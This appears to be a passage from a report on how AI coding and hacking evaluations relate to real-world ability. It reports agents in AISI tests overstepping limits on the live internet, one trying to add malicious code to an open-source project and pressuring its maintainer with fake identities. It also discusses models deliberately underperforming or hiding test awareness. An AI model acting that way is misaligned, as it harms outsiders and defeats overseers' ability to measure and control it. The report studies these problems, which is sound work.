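Later the same month, agents in AISI's own tests acted against people who had nothing to do with the tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

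In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI detected unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, AISI called the incident its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

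AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. They did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI could not say for certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

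The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits in nine of 43 runs (21%), but because those nine were not independent, the rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so in another test.

AISI is building finer network controls into its ranges and will require a reason for any internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and adding more checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

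Isolating an agent from the internet keeps it from inflating its score by looking up a solution. But isolation also takes away tools and information that a real attacker would have, so a low score may understate the danger. AISI could allow downloads from approved sites, though it would have to guess in advance which tools an agent might need. Isolation also makes it harder to test attacks that begin by deceiving an employee, because the evaluator has to simulate the employee as well as the computers.

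These changes make comparisons over time harder. On Zero Energy, for example, the models may have built their own tools partly because they had no internet access to download what they needed.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model could also lower its score by recognising a test and deliberately doing badly. The evidence is too weak to show whether this has affected published results. METR thinks a model like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could recognise METR's tasks as tests relatively easily. It examined 81 records with visible reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. Only 31 of these came from tasks that measure ability, and the rest came from scenarios that test behaviour. The monitor that searched most of the records had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR also noted that the model's horizon was in line with the trend and with other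 benchmarks, though this could also happen if the model held back on every test. METR judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, but acknowledged that it might not find direct evidence even if it occurred. Results for newer models are no easier to interpret. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment, while Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5. According to Transformer, OpenAI warned that this could mean Sol notices tests less often, or that it notices them and doesn't say so.

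## Do higher scores mean better programming and hacking outside the tests?

An agent can pass a programming test without cheating and still write code that a project's maintainers would reject. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions that METR had them review, which came from agents released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Programmers with newer AI tools write far more code than before, but the number of releases they publish has grown much less. In hacking, models have found serious faults in a real cloud platform and solved exercises that people with chatbots could not. Neither result shows how the models would do against a capable defender.

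### Would maintainers accept the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into its code. They check that a change works, but also want readable code, documentation and new tests that will catch future mistakes. SWE-bench's hidden tests check only how the program behaves.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two standards on 18 issues from two large, mature projects. Maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, attempted the issues, and its solutions passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read one solution for each of 15 issues and judged none ready to merge.

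Only four of these 15 solutions had passed the tests. All four had too few new tests, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one acceptable, a third of the time the original work had taken. A maintainer who spotted the faults quickly might still have saved time. But four is a small sample. Even if 53% of all passing solutions were good enough to merge, there would be a 5% chance that none of the four were.

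METR (2026) ran a larger study with four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI solutions, covering 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. To measure how much their decisions varied, METR also gave them 47 of the developers' own fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

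METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% scores 50%. After the adjustment, models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 fixes. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could be from about 53% to 81%, which would turn the raw 34% into a score between 42% and 64%.

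The models benefited because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the only fault that all four passing solutions had shared in 2025. But they were also at a disadvantage, because each agent had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompts could prevent many of the rejections.

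The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected most of the additional solutions for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality, while GPT-5's code quality was much lower than that of Anthropic's models. METR calculated the 50% time horizon from both sets of decisions, and the table shows how much the results differ.

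| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Sonnet 4.5, the difference is a factor of six, or about a year of progress if horizons double every 4.7 months. The exact values are unreliable because METR had to extrapolate from SWE-bench tasks, which cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large difference in level robust.

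It is much less clear whether acceptable code is improving more slowly than test scores. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so its acceptance rate is not a reliable estimate for Claude Fable 5, which scored 95% on the same benchmark nine months later.

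### Are programmers faster with AI?

The best-known experiment on working programmers used tools that are now old. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

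Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. They were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

This seems hard to reconcile with METR's time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since the trial's tasks took two hours on average. METR suspects that part of the discrepancy comes from the work needed to turn a passing solution into an acceptable one. Another possible explanation is that METR's horizons use newcomers' working times, while the trial's programmers knew their code well. But the 18 issues in METR's comparison, which came from two of the trial's projects, were not unusually hard for the model, even though experts had set the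 times. With a one-hour horizon and a typical slope of 0.6, it should pass the tests on about 44% of tasks that take 1.3 hours, and it passed on 38%.

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) reports results for 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had been in the first trial now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on completion time.

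METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Suppose a programmer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time for a fifth of them by 80% but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 16% of her time, but if she keeps the tasks it speeds up out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

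METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

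### One company's attempt to double its output

Records of ordinary work avoid the problem of withheld tasks, because nobody has to give up AI for an experiment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit their use of AI. The data cover 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

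Active programmers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase came from AI, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues' preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

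Even 1.46 is uncertain, because programmers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and people who produce more also accumulate more AI-written code. Two other statistical methods gave average effects after adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. But these methods probably understate a benefit that grows with use.

He et al. found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so engineers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per engineer between July 2025 and April 2026.

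The study can't show whether models with higher test scores produced more of the gain, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 while programmers were also using AI more heavily. When He and colleagues added a made-up model release in August 2025 to their analysis, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

The benefit also varied with the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant. Newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. The weaker result for older projects fits the poor results in the trial by Becker et al., which took place in large, mature projects. He et al. consider their own results an upper bound for the industry, because few companies have so many new projects and such generous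 budgets.

### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub to find out how much of the extra code that AI tools help produce becomes finished software. They studied tools that complete code as the programmer types, adopted in the sample in 2022, and agents, adopted between February and December 2025, so the results mostly predate the models of 2026.

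The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer from exactly one year earlier. Programmers from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison, because many use AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows the combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone. A commit is a recorded set of changes to the code.

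| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Both are imperfect measures of useful work. Models can write long-winded code, which inflates the number of lines, while a release counts once however many improvements it contains, so a team that publishes a new version every month could double its work without publishing more releases. The figures are also averages of individual percentage changes, so an occasional contributor who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100.

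Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, particularly in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

#### Review and demand set the pace

Writing code is only one part of producing software. Suppose a new feature takes ten hours of work, four to write and six to plan, review and release. An agent that writes the code ten times as fast reduces the total to 6.4 hours, so the team can produce 56% more features. If reviewers need an extra hour because they don't know the code, the gain falls to 35%. The team may not produce any more features if customers don't want them.

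Demirer and colleagues use a production function in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, the function is:

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here C is the amount of code, H is the human work that follows and Y is the output of the stage. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If H stays the same, doubling C raises output by 21%, and increasing C without limit raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output when H is fixed. Releases can therefore grow slowly even while models get better at writing code very rapidly.

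At the company that He and colleagues studied, review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

The company therefore reached its target partly by having people check less. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure does not capture defects, outages or code that is hard to maintain, and these problems may take more than a few months to appear.

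Other organisations may not have cut human review as much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The difference disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very prolific contributors.

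### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise in which a model found the five-step route to other researchers' data. AISI's staff used several models to search a test copy of its research platform, with the same defences as the real one but no real data. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

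The staff tried three methods. A coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, an agent probed the running system by itself, and a security researcher guided a model and approved each action. Both methods that used the running system found the five-step route. The code review produced the most warnings of serious faults, but many of those faults were less serious than the model rated them or impossible to exploit. It was the easiest method to start but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to sort through the warnings.

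The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, and every model found something worth fixing. This is good evidence that models can help defenders, at least those with access to the source code and engineers who can judge the reports. It is weaker evidence about attacks because the agent didn't have to break in first; it showed what a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account might do.

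The exercise also provides some evidence about detection, which cyber ranges lack. A basic commercial alert system detected none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login credentials. A company with only the basic system might therefore have missed the attack. Better monitoring would have given a company a chance to respond, but nobody tried to stop the agent, so the exercise can't show whether a response would have come in time.

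AISI does not name the models, so readers cannot compare their success here with their test scores. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar case study of defensive use, but it worked with AISI, so the two exercises are not fully independent.

### Can novices now do what they couldn't in 2025?

RAND first tested whether AI helped people with hacking exercises. The participants included novices and technically skilled people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had up to eight hours and could use chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbots, and participants almost never solved the harder exercises.

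Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same exercises to Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these exercises.

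This is plausible, but the second test did not include novices. It measured what an agent could do with simple instructions from researchers, who presumably knew what a solution looked like and when a process had stopped working. A trial with beginners could show how often they give up, misunderstand the result or fail to install the software. The two tests also used different models in different ways, so the improvement could come from better models, from letting an agent act by itself, or from both.

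One model also used progress that a different model had already made on a target. Sperisen and colleagues point out that real attackers could do the same on systems that defenders have only partly repaired. The earlier progress may also have made at least one attempt easier than a fresh start. Because the targets had no defenders, the result is evidence about access to hacking skills, not about success against a protected organisation.

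### Why scores can be too high or too low

Even METR's merge studies leave out some of the hardest parts of programming. For the 2025 comparison, METR chose issues with clear descriptions and many existing tests, so the agent didn't have to find out what users wanted. Nobody had to maintain its code for years, either. Hacking tests usually leave out defenders, which is one reason the NCSC is cautious about the results on Zero Energy.

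Tests can also make models look less useful than they are, because people using an agent can give it better tools and correct its mistakes. In both merge studies, one comment from a maintainer might have fixed some of the faults. But 60% of the solutions METR reviewed in 2025 had at least four of the five kinds of fault it looked for, so one comment often would not have been enough.

Repeated attempts help an attacker more than a maintainer, because an attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked. If 10% of an agent's code changes are good enough to merge, a maintainer who receives 20 has to read them all to find about two worth merging.

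Attackers also don't need maintainable code, so the faults that made maintainers reject so many solutions matter much less in hacking. The vulnerabilities that GPT-6 Astra found in Irregular's tests would be valuable to an attacker however many other attempts failed. A defender using the same model has to check every warning, as AISI's engineers did, and then fix the vulnerabilities without breaking the system.
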